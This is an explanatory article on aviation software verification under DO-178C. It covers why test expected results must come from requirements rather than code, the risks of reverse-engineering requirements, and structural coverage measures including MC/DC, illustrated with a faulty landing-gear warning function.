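# Requirements-based verification and the rule against deriving tests from code

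## What does aviation guidance ask of software tests?

Requirements-based verification checks a program against a written statement of what it must do. Engineers derive each test's inputs and expected result from that statement, not from the code. Civil aviation has organised its approval of software around this practice since 1992. The current guidance is DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*.

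### The document and who accepts it

RTCA, a standards body in Washington, publishes and sells DO-178C. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same text as ED-12C. Neither version is law. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes DO-178C as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing that airborne software meets the airworthiness regulations. A company may propose another means, but if it chooses DO-178C, it must follow the standard in all applicable respects. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) takes the same position and adds that any alternative must ensure an equivalent level of software safety.

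*Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, gives the history of the DO-178 series. The first DO-178 came out in 1982, DO-178A in 1985, and DO-178B, a complete rewrite, in December 1992. The committee for DO-178C met from March 2005 to November 2011 with instructions to stay compatible with DO-178B wherever it could, and it produced an update rather than another rewrite. *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012) goes through the changes one by one and describes the committee's aim as improving the text "without raising the bar". So an explanation of DO-178B's testing objectives usually still holds for DO-178C. The FAA also lets companies with a sound DO-178B process keep using it for new software, on certain conditions.

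DO-178B also introduced the five software levels that DO-178C keeps. The level depends on the worst thing that could happen to the aircraft if the software misbehaved. The table below shows the failure condition for each level, as given in *What Is DO-178C?*, a guide from Jama Software, which sells requirements tools. The table's descriptions condense the definitions that Pothon reproduces.

| Level | Worst failure condition | What it means in flight |
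|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft |
| B | Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, a crew too strained to do its tasks reliably, or serious or fatal injuries to a few occupants |
| C | Major | A significant loss of safety margin or a significant rise in crew workload |
| D | Minor | A slight loss of safety margin or a slight rise in crew workload |
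| E | No safety effect | Nothing that affects safety or the crew's work |

The system safety assessment, a separate process, assigns the level before DO-178C is applied. The level determines which objectives the developer must meet. An objective is a result to demonstrate, for example that the source code complies with the low-level requirements. DO-178C also describes activities that would achieve each objective, but Holloway and Graydon point out that these are only suggestions, so a developer may plan different ones if the authority agrees. Level E has no objectives. From level D up to A, the number of objectives grows, and someone other than the author must do more of the checking.

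### From a system need to running code

To illustrate the chain of documents, suppose an aircraft needs a warning that sounds when the crew is about to land with the wheels up. The safety assessment puts the warning software at Level A, so every objective applies.

The engineers responsible for the whole aircraft start with a system requirement that the crew be warned if the aircraft is low and slow and its landing gear is not down. They allocate this requirement to software, and the software team turns it into a high-level requirement, which describes the software's behavior from the outside: "Turn the gear warning on when height is below 800 feet, airspeed is below 160 knots, and at least one of the three gear legs is not locked down. Otherwise keep it off."

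A programmer could not yet code from that without deciding, for example, which function does the comparison and what units the height is in. Low-level requirements specify these details. One might describe a function that takes the height in whole feet, the speed in whole knots and a flag called *all_locked*, and returns true if the height is less than 800, the speed is less than 160 and the flag is false. Another would describe the function that works out *all_locked* from the three leg sensors. The programmer writes source code from these requirements, and a compiler and linker turn it into the executable code that the aircraft's computer runs.

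George Romanski sat on the committee that wrote DO-178C and in 2014 was president of Verocel, which makes verification tools. In Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, published that year, he distinguishes the two kinds of requirement in much this way. High-level requirements express the software's intended behaviour at its boundary with the system and need not reflect how the program is built. Low-level requirements are detailed enough for someone to write the software directly from them. The objectives for verifying low-level requirements begin at Level C. At Level D, the developer has to show only that the executable code satisfies the high-level requirements.

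Each step in the chain needs traceability, a record that links items in both directions. Starting from the gear-warning requirement, a reviewer should be able to find the low-level requirements and the code that implement it. A gap means that somebody forgot to build something. Starting from a line of code, the reviewer should be able to trace it up to a requirement, and a gap there means the program contains something nobody asked for. Rapita Systems, another tool vendor, describes the upward path as running from source code through each layer of requirements to the system requirements. Romanski told Electronic Design that several low-level requirements may implement one high-level requirement, and that one low-level requirement may serve several high-level ones. His company began attaching written explanations to the less obvious links because the engineers auditing its projects kept asking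 about them.

According to Pothon, the trace from requirements to test cases helps the team check that every requirement has tests. The trace from test cases to test procedures, which are the instructions for running them, shows that every case has a procedure. The trace from procedures to results shows that the team ran every procedure.

A derived requirement arises from a design decision and does not trace directly to any higher-level requirement. For example, suppose the designers of the gear warning notice that the altimeter can mark a reading as invalid, a case the high-level requirement does not cover. They add a requirement that the input function pass on a height of zero feet in that case, so the software treats the aircraft as low. DO-178C widened the definition a little. As Pothon explains, a requirement that does trace upwards can also count as derived if it specifies behaviour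 beyond that in the higher-level requirement.

Derived requirements get special handling because nobody outside the software team has seen them. The developer must write down why each one exists and pass it to the system engineers, including those who do the safety assessment. If the altimeter is broken, the seemingly cautious zero-feet rule could set off the warning during a slow climb after the crew has raised the gear, and a crew that hears false warnings may learn to ignore real ones. The safety engineers can judge that risk better than the programmer who chose the value.

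All of this is verification, the comparison of a product with its requirements. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a NASA tutorial on one of DO-178B's testing objectives, expresses verification as the question "are we building the system right?" Validation checks whether the requirements describe the right system. Under NASA's software engineering handbook, teams settle that with the customer. If 800 feet is too low for a gear warning, software that meets the requirement will pass every test based on it and still give the warning too late.

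DO-178C leaves validation of the system requirements to others, a point Holloway and Graydon emphasize. They reconstructed the argument that the guidance implies but never states, and found that it draws a conclusion about safety from premises that are only about correctness. That inference is generally bad, since software can do exactly what its requirements state and still be dangerous. They accept it here on the assumption that a separate safety process has produced requirements that together include everything safety needs. If those requirements are bad, a team can follow DO-178C faithfully, implement them correctly, and still produce hazardous software.

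### The rule

Every test comes from a requirement, whether high-level, low-level or derived. Engineers choose inputs and use the requirement's text to work out what the software should do with them. Once they have confirmed that every requirement has adequate tests, they measure which parts of the code those tests exercised. If some code did not run, they look for the reason. Any test they add must also come from a requirement, and they may not write one to fit the untested code.

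Hayhurst and colleagues quote the clearest official statement of the rule, which comes from DO-248A, a question-and-answer companion to DO-178B. It explains that DO-178B does not call for structural testing, meaning tests written from the source code, because such tests do not meet the objective, and that any additional testing a project needs "should be requirements-based testing". Romanski told Electronic Design more bluntly that generating tests from the structure of the code violates DO-178C and that the FAA's designated reviewers should fail it. The main worry is that such a test records what the code does instead of what it should do.

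A test case consists of inputs, any starting conditions, and an expected result, which is the output that counts as correct. Testers call the source of the expected result the test oracle. For the gear warning, one case sets the height to 799 feet and the speed to 150 knots with one leg unlocked, and expects the warning to be on. A second case changes only the height, to 800 feet, and expects the warning to be off, because the requirement applies only "below 800 feet". The oracle here is the requirement, so the tester can fill in both expected results before anyone has written the program.

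The rule also covers robustness tests, which use abnormal inputs. Some developers had treated these as an addition to the requirements-based tests, but Pothon reports that DO-178C made clear that robustness tests must come from requirements too. In the example, a tester who marks the altimeter reading as invalid gets the expected result from the derived requirement. Without that requirement, the tester would have no expected result, which would reveal a gap in the requirements.

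Earlier aviation guidance was less firm about deriving tests from requirements rather than code. DO-178A referred to "structure-based testing". According to a DO-248A discussion paper that Hayhurst and colleagues quote, it required structural testing without defining what kind was acceptable or how much each software level needed. DO-178B mentions neither structural nor structure-based testing, but the older idea persisted, and Hayhurst and colleagues partly blame DO-178A's language for the confusion they still saw in 2001. The DO-178C committee tightened the text again. It removed a note that, in Pothon's view, could have led readers to base the number of test cases on the coverage they had to reach, and it added an explicit provision that only requirements-based tests count when a team measures coverage.

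### Who may check whose work

In DO-178C, independence means separation between the person who produces an item and the person who verifies it. DO-178B defined the term in its glossary. DO-178C puts a reworded definition in the verification chapter because, as Pothon explains, the older text had not made the point prominent enough there. DO-178C has no requirements for a company's internal organisation, so the verifier can be a colleague at the next desk, as long as that colleague did not produce the item. Jama Software adds that the team must document the separation.

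The demand for independence rises sharply at Level B. Holloway and Graydon list ten objectives, not counting those on coverage, that require it from that level upwards. For example, a second person has to confirm that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, and that both the source code and the executable code comply with the low-level requirements.

That last objective affects who may write the tests, since a team shows that executable code complies with a requirement by testing it. Is independence satisfied if the programmer writes the test cases and a colleague only runs them? EUROCAE answered a very similar question about DO-330, the companion standard for software tools. It said that because the tool is what is being verified, the people who create the verification cases for tools at the two most demanding qualification levels should not be the people who developed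 the tool. The same reasoning applies to low-level tests under DO-178C, so at Levels A and B, whoever coded the gear-warning function should not also create its low-level test cases.

At Level C the objective has no such condition, so one person may write both the function and its tests, but the tests must still come from the requirements. The rule about where tests come from is therefore separate from the rule about who writes them, and a project can satisfy either one while breaking the other.

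### Specification and proof

Testing checks only a sample of a program's behaviour. The gear-warning function accepts millions of combinations of height and speed, and no tester will try them all. A mathematical proof can cover every combination. The FAA and EASA both recognise DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C for projects that use formal methods such as mathematical proof.

A proof needs a formal specification, which is a statement, in a language with exact meaning, of what a program must satisfy. The English requirement for the gear warning becomes a logical formula in which the result is true if and only if *height* < 800 and *speed* < 160 and *all_locked* is false. A proof shows that the program satisfies the formula for every permitted input. People seldom write such proofs by hand and instead use a prover, a program that searches for a proof or checks the steps of one.

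The specification of a single function is often written as a contract made up of contract clauses. A precondition is a clause that must hold when the function starts, for instance that *height* is not negative. A postcondition, such as the formula above, is a clause that the function guarantees will hold when it finishes. The prover checks the program against these clauses but cannot check whether they are the right ones. If someone types 80 instead of 800 in both the postcondition and the code, the proof still succeeds.

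Provers often need hints, called proof annotations, written into the program. For example, the function that computes *all_locked* might loop over the three gear legs. To reason about the loop, the prover needs a loop invariant, a statement that holds before the first pass and after each one. Here the invariant could be "*all_locked* is true exactly when every leg checked so far is locked." Another common annotation is a lemma, a smaller fact that the prover establishes first and then uses in the main proof. The prover checks these annotations too. If an invariant is false, the proof fails and somebody has to fix it, but a contract clause that specifies the wrong behavior can be proved without any error being reported.

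## Why may a test not be taken from the code?

DO-248A gives the official reasons for the rule in a few short paragraphs of FAQ 44, the same answer that rules out structural testing. Hayhurst and colleagues reprint that answer. Most of it concerns the errors that tests written from the source code miss, and a small faulty program makes the argument easier to follow.

### One wrong word in the gear warning

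The gear-warning requirement has three conditions. L means the aircraft is low (below 800 feet), S means it is slow (below 160 knots), and U means the gear is up (strictly, at least one leg is not locked down). The warning should sound if and only if L, S and U are all true.

Suppose the programmer types "or" where the second "and" belongs, so that the function computes L and (S or U). At 800 feet or higher, this makes no difference. Below 800 feet, the program is wrong for two of the four combinations of S and U.

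| Situation | Warning required | Warning from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| High, any speed, gear up or down | Off | Off |
| Low, slow, gear up | On | On |
| Low, slow, gear down | Off | **On** |
| Low, fast, gear up | Off | **On** |
| Low, fast, gear down | Off | Off |

An aircraft making a normal landing is low and slow with its gear down, so the crew would hear a false alarm on every approach and somebody would soon report it. The low, fast, gear-up case is easier to overlook. It might arise just after take-off, if the crew raises the gear and the aircraft passes 160 knots before it reaches 800 feet.

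A tester who works from the source file sees that a low aircraft with its gear up satisfies the expression at any speed. This tester writes a test at 500 feet and 200 knots with one leg unlocked, expecting the warning to be on, and the test passes. Another tester, who has only the requirement, picks the same inputs to check that speed matters. This tester expects the warning to be off, and the test fails the first time it runs.

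### The argument of FAQ 44

FAQ 44 starts with requirements that nobody coded. Structural tests cannot find them, because the tester starts from the code. For example, if the programmer forgot the derived requirement about invalid altimeter readings, the input function has no code for such readings, and a tester who reads the function has no reason to try one.

Even a tester who takes every expected result from the requirement can miss a fault by choosing the inputs from the code. Suppose the warning function leaves out the gear and computes only L and S. The tester reads it, sees two conditions to vary, and keeps the gear up in every test. The program correctly gives a warning when the aircraft is low and slow, and none when it is low and fast or high and slow. But it would also sound the warning on every normal landing, with the gear down, which the tester had no reason to test.

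FAQ 44 also says that testers have "a natural tendency to consider outputs of the actual code" as the expected results. It cites no study for this, but the tendency is easy to understand, because working out an expected result from a requirement takes more time and thought than running the program. According to FAQ 44, the bias cannot occur when the tester determines the expected outputs by analysing the requirements. Doing so does prevent copying from the code, but a tester can still misread a vague requirement in the same way as the programmer did, and the test will then pass even though the code is wrong.

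FAQ 44 also warns that structural tests may miss simple coding errors. The stray "or" is one such error, and "at most 800" where the requirement has "below 800" would be another. A tester reading the code picks exactly 800 feet, sees that the comparison is true, and expects a warning. FAQ 44 presents this as a separate point, but whether a test catches such an error largely depends on where its expected result comes from. If the expected result for 800 feet came from the requirement, the same test would fail and expose the error.

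Hayhurst and colleagues object more generally that structural tests give no information about whether the code does what the requirements specify, or whether it makes the right decisions for the right reasons. Structural tests also cannot rule out unintended functions. Suppose the programmer left in a routine, meant for the test bench, that silences the warning after ten seconds. A tester working from the code would write a test whose expected result is silence at eleven seconds, and it would pass even though the routine is dangerous. A requirements-based test that ran for longer than ten seconds would fail. If all the requirements-based tests were shorter, the routine would never run, and structural coverage analysis would show its lines as unexecuted.

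### Why a copied result carries no information

Suppose program P gives output P(x) for input x, and the requirement specifies output R(x). A test runs P on x and compares P(x) with an expected result. If the expected result is R(x), the test passes exactly when P's output for x is correct. If the tester instead uses P(x) as the expected result, the test compares P(x) with itself, so every deterministic program (one that always gives the same output for the same input) passes, whether or not its output is correct.

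The same thing can be put in terms of probability. A passed test is evidence of correctness only to the extent that a correct program is likelier to pass it than a faulty one. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the program is correct change as follows:

odds after the test = odds before × Pr(pass | correct) ÷ Pr(pass | faulty)

When a test's expected results are copied from the code, the probability of passing is 1 whether or not the code is correct. Passing even ten thousand such tests therefore doesn't change the odds that the code is correct.

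This assumes that nobody judges the output before recording it. If an engineer sees "warning on" and objects because they remember the requirement R, they are checking the output against R from memory, and the test is only as reliable as their attention. It also assumes that the expected result comes from the same program that is under test. When it comes from a different program, tests taken from code become useful.

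Suppose a team records the outputs of version 1 and replays the same inputs on version 2. Each test passes when the two versions agree. A programmer who wants to reorganise the code without changing its behaviour needs this, but a test that fails may have found either a new fault or a repair. Once somebody corrects the "or" in the gear warning, the recorded test for low, fast and gear up will fail. It is a fault-enforcing test, one that passes on faulty code and fails on the corrected version. A hurried maintainer might restore the fault to make the test pass again.

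Tests derived from the code can also check the compiler and the processor. A tester can work out by hand what the source code should produce and compare that with what the compiled program does on the aircraft's computer. A mismatch points to the compiler or the processor. According to Hayhurst and colleagues, structural testing can at best confirm that the object code and the processor properly implement the source code. One could add that inputs chosen from the code may also reveal errors such as a division by zero, since a program that crashes fails a test whatever result the tester expected.

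### How far the rule reaches

People can interpret the rule in at least three ways. The weakest version forbids only taking expected results from the code. A stricter version also forbids choosing inputs by looking at the code. The strictest would stop the tester from seeing the code at all.

The ban on copied results has the full support of the guidance, and the algebra above leaves little room to argue with it.

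The guidance also supports the ban on code-derived inputs, since FAQ 44 defines structural testing as running "test scenarios written from the source code", and a scenario includes its inputs. Sun, Brain and colleagues write in *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* that the tests come from the requirements only and must not use the internal structure of the implementation.

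The case for this ban is weaker, though. An engineer could read the faulty expression L and (S or U) and choose four inputs so that each part decides the outcome at least once: low, slow, gear down; low, fast, gear up; low, fast, gear down; and high, slow, gear down. If the expected results then come from the requirement, the first two tests fail and expose the fault. Inputs chosen from the code can therefore be good at exposing faults in code that exists. They do badly when code is missing, as with the function that ignored the gear. An engineer could reasonably want them in addition to the requirements-based tests.

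The guidance permits something close to taking a test from the code. An engineer may use code that never ran during testing to find where a test is missing, but has to take the inputs and the expected result from the requirement.

Following the rule strictly costs money. Sun and colleagues estimate from their experience in the field that testing one function against its low-level requirements takes two days on average. A project of 250,000 lines, with 25 lines to a function, would therefore need 20,000 days. They call this 50 person-years, but at 220 working days a year it is closer to 90. A tool that generated tests from the code would save most of that time. Romanski told Electronic Design that companies sell such tools, and that using them is tempting when the low-level requirements are already close to the code.

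Sun and colleagues also generated tests automatically, but from requirements instead of code. An engineer writes the low-level requirement as a precondition and a postcondition. A tool called CBMC, which searches for inputs that satisfy a given condition, then generates the tests without using the body of the function. From the requirement "M is at least 0 and N is at most 1000", their method derives eight combinations to test, including M at exactly 0, N at exactly 1000, and values beyond each limit. They tried it on two Rolls-Royce components, a health monitor and a temperature sensor. The generated tests ran every statement in ten of the eleven subprograms and 68.75 percent of the statements in the other. The trial was small, and running every statement is a weak measure of thoroughness, but it suggests that tests generated without consulting the code can reach most of it.

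The guidance does not forbid testers from seeing the code. Hayhurst and colleagues say that the person testing the low-level requirements does "not necessarily know" how the programmer implemented them, but they give this only as a reason for measuring coverage. Even at Levels A and B, independence excludes only the author of the code, not everyone who has read it. Somebody also has to read the code to explain a coverage gap.

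Still, it helps to keep the code from testers, because a tester who knows what the program does can copy its behaviour into the tests without meaning to. The same worry applies to a language model that has the code in its input when it writes the tests. For human engineers, Sun and colleagues suggest that one person write the contracts for some modules and the code for others, but never both for the same module.

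### Requirements written from finished code

All of this assumes that the requirement was written before the code. Suppose the faulty gear-warning function already exists and has no low-level requirement. An engineer reads it and writes one: "Return true if the height is less than 800 and either the speed is less than 160 or *all_locked* is false." A tester then derives tests from that sentence without opening the source file, and every test passes. The tester has obeyed the rule even in its strictest form, but the tests are worth no more than if their expected outputs had been copied from the code, because the engineer copied the requirement R from the program P.

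Engineers call this reverse engineering. DO-178C defines it as "developing higher level software data from existing software data" (quoted in Rierson, *Reverse Engineering*). The fullest study of it in aviation is *Reverse Engineering for Software and Digital Systems* (Romanski, DeWalt and Daniels, 2016). The FAA sponsored the study, but it is not FAA policy. Romanski's company, Verocel, does reverse engineering commercially.

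Romanski and colleagues define reverse engineering as using the code to write the requirements. Requirements can still be written after the code exists without reverse engineering, provided the people writing them cannot see the code. If a project's records don't show whether the writers used the code, a reviewer should assume that some reverse engineering took place.

DO-178B is inconsistent about whether reverse engineering is allowed. One clause lets developers use it to regenerate missing or inadequate data. Another says that developers produce the low-level requirements from the high-level ones, and Romanski and colleagues observe that a reverse-engineering project cannot comply with that wording.

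Teams may work in this order because they bought a library without documents, inherited an old program, or built a prototype that became the product. *Adapting DO-178C Processes by Implementing a Reverse Engineering Technique* (2014), for instance, proposes a way to create the missing DO-178C data for third-party libraries and applications.

The practice also seems to be common. A 2010 survey by Romanski and colleagues received 162 replies about software, roughly 30 percent from people who approve software. Forty percent of respondents had worked on at least one reverse-engineering project. Of the 64 who gave the source of their low-level requirements, 53 had taken at least some from code, and 22 had taken more than half. People who use the method may have been more likely to reply, so these figures cannot be used to estimate a rate for the whole industry.

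### What the authorities feared

In June 2003 the Certification Authorities Software Team, a group of specialists from aviation authorities, published its concerns in the position paper CAST-18. Romanski and colleagues reply to each one. Several of the concerns apply directly to the faulty gear warning. The requirements may follow the source code so closely that they add nothing to it. There may be nobody left who knows why the programmer made a particular choice. The code, and therefore the requirements, may lack functions that the aircraft needs. A "derived requirement" may be only a label for code whose purpose nobody understands.

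CAST-18 also raised the difficulty of recognising unwanted code. Romanski and colleagues give the example of debugging code. Programmers often add instructions that record a program's internal state while they debug it, and sometimes forget to remove them. A reviewer would normally notice that no requirement calls for this code. But if an engineer writes requirements from the finished program, the leftover code gets a requirement and then a test, and no longer looks unwanted.

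Another of their examples shows how little a reviewer may learn from a requirement taken from code. The system requirement is to inhibit reverse thrust when there is no weight on the wheels. The corresponding software requirement is to set a signal called REVERSE THRUST to TRUE when bit 7 of a certain memory address is zero. A tester could check the software requirement perfectly without learning whether TRUE means that reverse thrust is available or inhibited, or whether zero means that the wheels carry weight.

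In ordinary development, each step starts from a document that the team assumes to be correct, so if the code disagrees with its requirement, the team changes the code. Reverse engineering starts from code of unknown quality. Romanski and colleagues accept that comparing this code with the new requirement can show that the requirement describes the code faithfully, but not that the code does what the aircraft needs. That knowledge has to come from outside the code, so they assign this check to subject matter experts, who know how the finished system should behave. A project will probably need several, since few people understand both an autopilot and its source code.

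### Conditions for accepting it

Their main condition is that a requirement must show some understanding of what the code is for. They would not permit requirements in pseudocode, which is program logic written in loose English, because someone can write it without understanding the code's purpose. They warn that tests based on such requirements "will exercise only the implementation", and that low-level testing would then lose much of its ability to detect wrong, missing or unintended functions.

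The gear warning shows why this condition might work. An engineer who must justify each part of L and (S or U) will soon have to explain why a low, slow aircraft with its wheels down needs a gear warning. There is no good reason, and looking for one exposes the fault, which would stay hidden if the engineer only copied the expression into English.

There are other conditions for writing requirements from code. The team should first place the code under configuration management, which records and controls every version. It should tell the authority openly in its plans that the requirements come from the code. Reviewers should check whether the code does more or less than the requirement needs, and whether anything went wrong in translating the code into requirements. Every robustness check in the code, such as a test for an invalid pointer, should get its own low-level requirement so that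 somebody tests it.

New behaviour found in the code must also be reported to the safety engineers. Romanski and colleagues describe a door whose latch has to stay open long enough for the door to swing. After a switch to a faster computer and a lighter latch, the latch closed too soon, so the programmer added a delay that held it open. This fixed the door, but the longer current heated the wire and created a fire hazard. The programmer had not told the people who could have foreseen it. A requirement copied from that code would have specified the delay, and a test of that requirement would have passed despite the hazard.

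### Evidence from projects, and the practitioners' complaint

Verocel's records give some support to the idea that writing requirements from code can uncover faults. Across 13 projects with about 250,000 effective lines of code, engineers logged 2,064 problems that they had to fix or should have fixed. They found 54 percent by analysis, typically while writing requirements from a more detailed layer such as the code, and only 10 percent with requirements-based functional tests. Errors in the code made up 71 percent of the problems. Romanski and colleagues say that after delivery customers reported only a few minor problems, which the company had already documented and judged inconsequential.

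These figures come from a company that sells the service, and they count only the faults its engineers noticed. Behaviour that was wrong but looked reasonable could have passed into the requirements unnoticed. The clean record after delivery is some reassurance, but a comparison that planted known faults and counted how many survived would be stronger evidence.

In one of the approved projects, Verocel wrote the low-level requirements for a run-time library for the Ada programming language from the library's source code. The FAA accepted the library for the Boeing 787, for applications up to Level A. However, the high-level requirements came from the Ada reference manual and a profile of the supported language features, so an outside document already defined what the functions should do. Many other projects, such as a custom-built gear warning, would lack such a document.

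Practitioners complain mainly about uneven treatment. In the survey, 18 percent of those who approve software said they reject any project that uses reverse engineering, yet developers reported that authorities initially rejected fewer than 5 percent of such projects. For 38 percent of projects, the authority asked for interpretations, constraints or data beyond what DO-178B describes. Fewer than 45 percent of the approvers used CAST-18. Romanski and colleagues found the extra demands troubling because clear guidance should not need special interpretation. The developers were mostly satisfied with how the FAA granted approvals, so they seem to have objected more to the lack of settled criteria than to the outcomes.

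Romanski and colleagues also reply to CAST-18 that many of its concerns apply to ordinary development, since programmers who write requirements before code also lose traceability and forget derived requirements. They add that a reviewer can check a low-level requirement against a high-level one whichever came first. This is fair as long as the high-level requirement has a source other than the code. If the high-level gear-warning requirement already says "and", a careful reviewer will catch the "or" below it. But 38 of 63 respondents had also derived at least some of their high-level requirements from source code. In such a project the "or" may appear at both levels, and catching it depends on the system requirements and on somebody who knows what a gear warning is for. Only about 60 percent of the developers said they had access to domain experts during this work.

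## How does structural coverage analysis enforce the rule?

Even when all the requirements-based tests pass, they may not have run all of the code. Structural coverage analysis identifies the parts they missed, and the team has to explain each one.

The requirements don't contain this information, because different programs can meet the same requirement. Hayhurst and colleagues describe a program that must detect a red stop light. One programmer might have it check the red lamp directly. Another might have it infer that the light is red when neither the green nor the yellow lamp is on, and this version has more logic to test.

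*An Investigation of Three Forms of the Modified Condition Decision Coverage Criterion* (Chilenski, 2001) uses the example of a program that classifies triangles by the lengths of their sides. A programmer can check once that the lengths form a triangle and then work out its type. But a programmer who works out the type first may need a separate validity check for each of the three types, and a test with one invalid triangle would reach only one of those checks. Chilenski therefore treats structural coverage mainly as a check on the requirements-based work, and secondarily as a way to find errors.

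### The order of work

The team first writes and reviews the requirements-based tests. For the gear warning, the inputs can be written in the order (L,S,U), with T for true and F for false, so TTF means low and slow with the gear down. The obvious tests of the requirement are TTT, where the warning should be on, and FTT, TFT and TTF, where one condition is false and the warning should be off.

Next, the team confirms that every requirement has tests with both normal and abnormal inputs. Engineers call this requirements coverage analysis. According to Hayhurst and colleagues, the team completes and reviews this step before analysing code coverage.

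The team then runs the tests on instrumented code. Usually a tool has added extra instructions, called probes, that record which statements ran and what value each condition had. Because the probes change the program, the team normally runs the same tests on the original code too and compares the results.

Hayhurst and colleagues describe an expression that calls two functions, one of which depends on something the other changes. The compiler may happen to call them in the right order in the original program, but in the wrong order once the probes are added. Probes also need memory and processor time, which a program with tight timing may not have to spare.

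Coverage tools can also be wrong. Santhanam, Chilenski and colleagues (2007), in *Software Verification Tools Assessment Study*, identified 31 such tools on the market, tried a prototype set of test programs on three of them, and found anomalies in all three. If a team wants to rely on a tool's output without checking it, DO-178B requires the team to qualify the tool, which means showing that it gives at least as much confidence as the work it replaces.

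Finally, the team lists the code that the tests did not exercise and resolves each gap. Under FAQ 43 of DO-248A, which Hayhurst and colleagues reprint, code counts as exercised only if it has run and somebody has compared its behaviour with the requirement it traces to. A test that calls the gear-warning function but does not check the result should therefore not count towards coverage, even though the probes record the call.

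### Statement coverage, decision coverage and MC/DC

DO-178C uses three main measures of coverage, and the more demanding ones apply at the higher software levels. Two of them depend on the difference between a condition and a decision. A condition is a true-or-false expression that contains no "and", "or" or "not", such as "height is below 800". A decision is a complete logical expression built from conditions, such as L and S and U.

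The certification authorities count every such expression as a decision, even if no "if" statement uses it, as Santhanam and colleagues explain in their summary of the authorities' position papers. The gear-warning function therefore contains a decision, although it only calculates and returns a value.

| Measure | What the tests must do | Levels | Fewest tests for L and S and U |
|---|---|---|---|
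| Statement coverage | Run every statement at least once | A, B, C | 1 |
| Decision coverage | Make every decision come out both true and false, and use every point of entry and exit | A, B | 2 |
| MC/DC | Achieve decision coverage, make every condition both true and false, and show that each condition changes the outcome by itself | A | 4 |

Level D has no structural coverage objective.

Statement coverage is easy to achieve and detects little. The gear-warning function can be written as one statement, so a single test covers it, however the statement combines "and" and "or". Hayhurst and colleagues call statement coverage a minimal requirement at best, and they quote Glenford Myers, who wrote a standard textbook on testing, as saying that it is generally considered useless.

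Decision coverage also misses the fault from the previous section, where the programmer typed L and (S or U). The tests TTT and FTT make this decision true and then false, so they achieve statement and decision coverage, and both pass despite the fault. A careful reviewer would already have rejected these tests because they never vary the speed or the gear. If the reviewer missed this, an MC/DC analysis would find the gap, because neither S nor U has been shown to affect the outcome.

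MC/DC does not check numbers closely, though. Tests at 500 feet and 5,000 feet are enough for the condition "height is below 800" because they make it true and then false, but they would also pass if the programmer had typed 1,800 instead of 800. Hayhurst and colleagues recommend at least three values for any such comparison: just below the limit, exactly on it, and just above it. For the gear warning, these would be 799, 800 and 801 feet. Good requirements-based testing calls for these values, but MC/DC does not require them.

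### Why n + 1 tests can be enough

Testing every combination of n independent true-or-false inputs takes 2ⁿ tests. MC/DC usually needs about n + 1.

For n conditions joined by "and", one test makes all of them true, and each of the other n tests makes exactly one false. With three conditions, this gives TTT, FTT, TFT and TTF. Comparing TTT with FTT shows the effect of the first condition, because only that condition changed and the outcome changed with it. Comparing TTT with TFT shows the effect of the second, and comparing TTT with TTF shows the effect of the third. For conditions joined by "or", the tester starts with all of them false and makes one true at a time.

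The saving from MC/DC is small for three conditions (four tests instead of eight) but grows quickly. With 36 conditions, MC/DC could take as few as 37 tests, while exhaustive testing would take 2³⁶, or about 69 billion. Running all of those at 100 tests a second would take nearly 22 years.

Expressions of that size are rare in aircraft, but they exist. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce Chilenski's count of the logical expressions in five Level A units from two aircraft models. Of about 20,000 expressions, 81 percent had only one condition, but two expressions had 36 or more.

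Chilenski and Miller (1994) published the first account of MC/DC in *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing*. They wanted to keep many of the benefits of exhaustive testing without its exponential growth in test cases. However, Hayhurst and Veerhusen, in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, cite a 1999 survey of the aviation software industry in which more than 75 percent of respondents said the MC/DC objective was difficult to meet, and 74 percent called its cost substantial or nearly prohibitive.

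### Unique-cause and masking MC/DC

DO-178B required the tester to show a condition's effect by changing that condition while holding all the others fixed. Engineers call this unique-cause MC/DC. The tester can't do this when the same condition appears twice in a decision, because changing one occurrence also changes the other.

Suppose another warning must sound when the aircraft is low and slow, or low and descending fast. A programmer might write this as (L and S) or (L and D), where D means "descending fast". DO-178B counts each appearance of L as a separate condition. A tester cannot test the second L in the unique-cause way, because that would require changing it while holding the first L fixed, and both always have the same value.

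Masking MC/DC lets other conditions change as long as they can't influence the outcome. If S is false, "L and S" is false whatever the height. The tester can therefore set S to false and D to true, and then change L. Both appearances of L change, but S masks the one beside it, so any change in the outcome must come from the L beside D.

The authorities had already accepted masking in practice under DO-178B, and Pothon reports that the new definition in DO-178C officially permits it. Chilenski recommended masking in 2001 because, in his comparison, it detected errors about as well as the unique-cause form and more sets of tests could satisfy it. Masking also needs fewer than n + 1 tests for some larger expressions.

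### The faulty gear warning, measured

The fault in L and (S or U) shows how much a coverage result depends on the source of the expected results. The table gives the six relevant input combinations.

| Inputs (L,S,U) | Warning required | Warning from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | On | On |
| FTT | Off | Off |
| TFT | Off | **On** |
| TTF | Off | **On** |
| FTF | Off | Off |
| TFF | Off | Off |

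Suppose a tester works from the code and wants full MC/DC with as few tests as possible. Four tests are enough, namely TTF, FTF, TFF and TFT. TTF and FTF differ only in L, and the faulty code's output changes from on to off, so this pair covers L. Likewise, TTF and TFF cover S, and TFT and TFF cover U. If the tester copies the expected results from the program, all four tests pass, and the project has 100 percent coverage and no failures.

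If the expected results for the same four inputs come from the requirement instead, tests TTF and TFT fail, because the warning should stay off but the faulty code turns it on. Coverage is still 100 percent, because the inputs and the code are the same.

The requirement's own tests are TTT, FTT, TFT and TTF. TFT and TTF again fail on the faulty code and expose the fault, but the tests' coverage is worse. TTT and FTT cover L. In this code, S can decide the outcome only when the aircraft is low and the gear is down, so covering S requires both TTF and TFF, and TFF is missing. U can decide the outcome only when the aircraft is low and fast, so covering it also requires TFF. Masking doesn't help, because no other combination can replace TFF.

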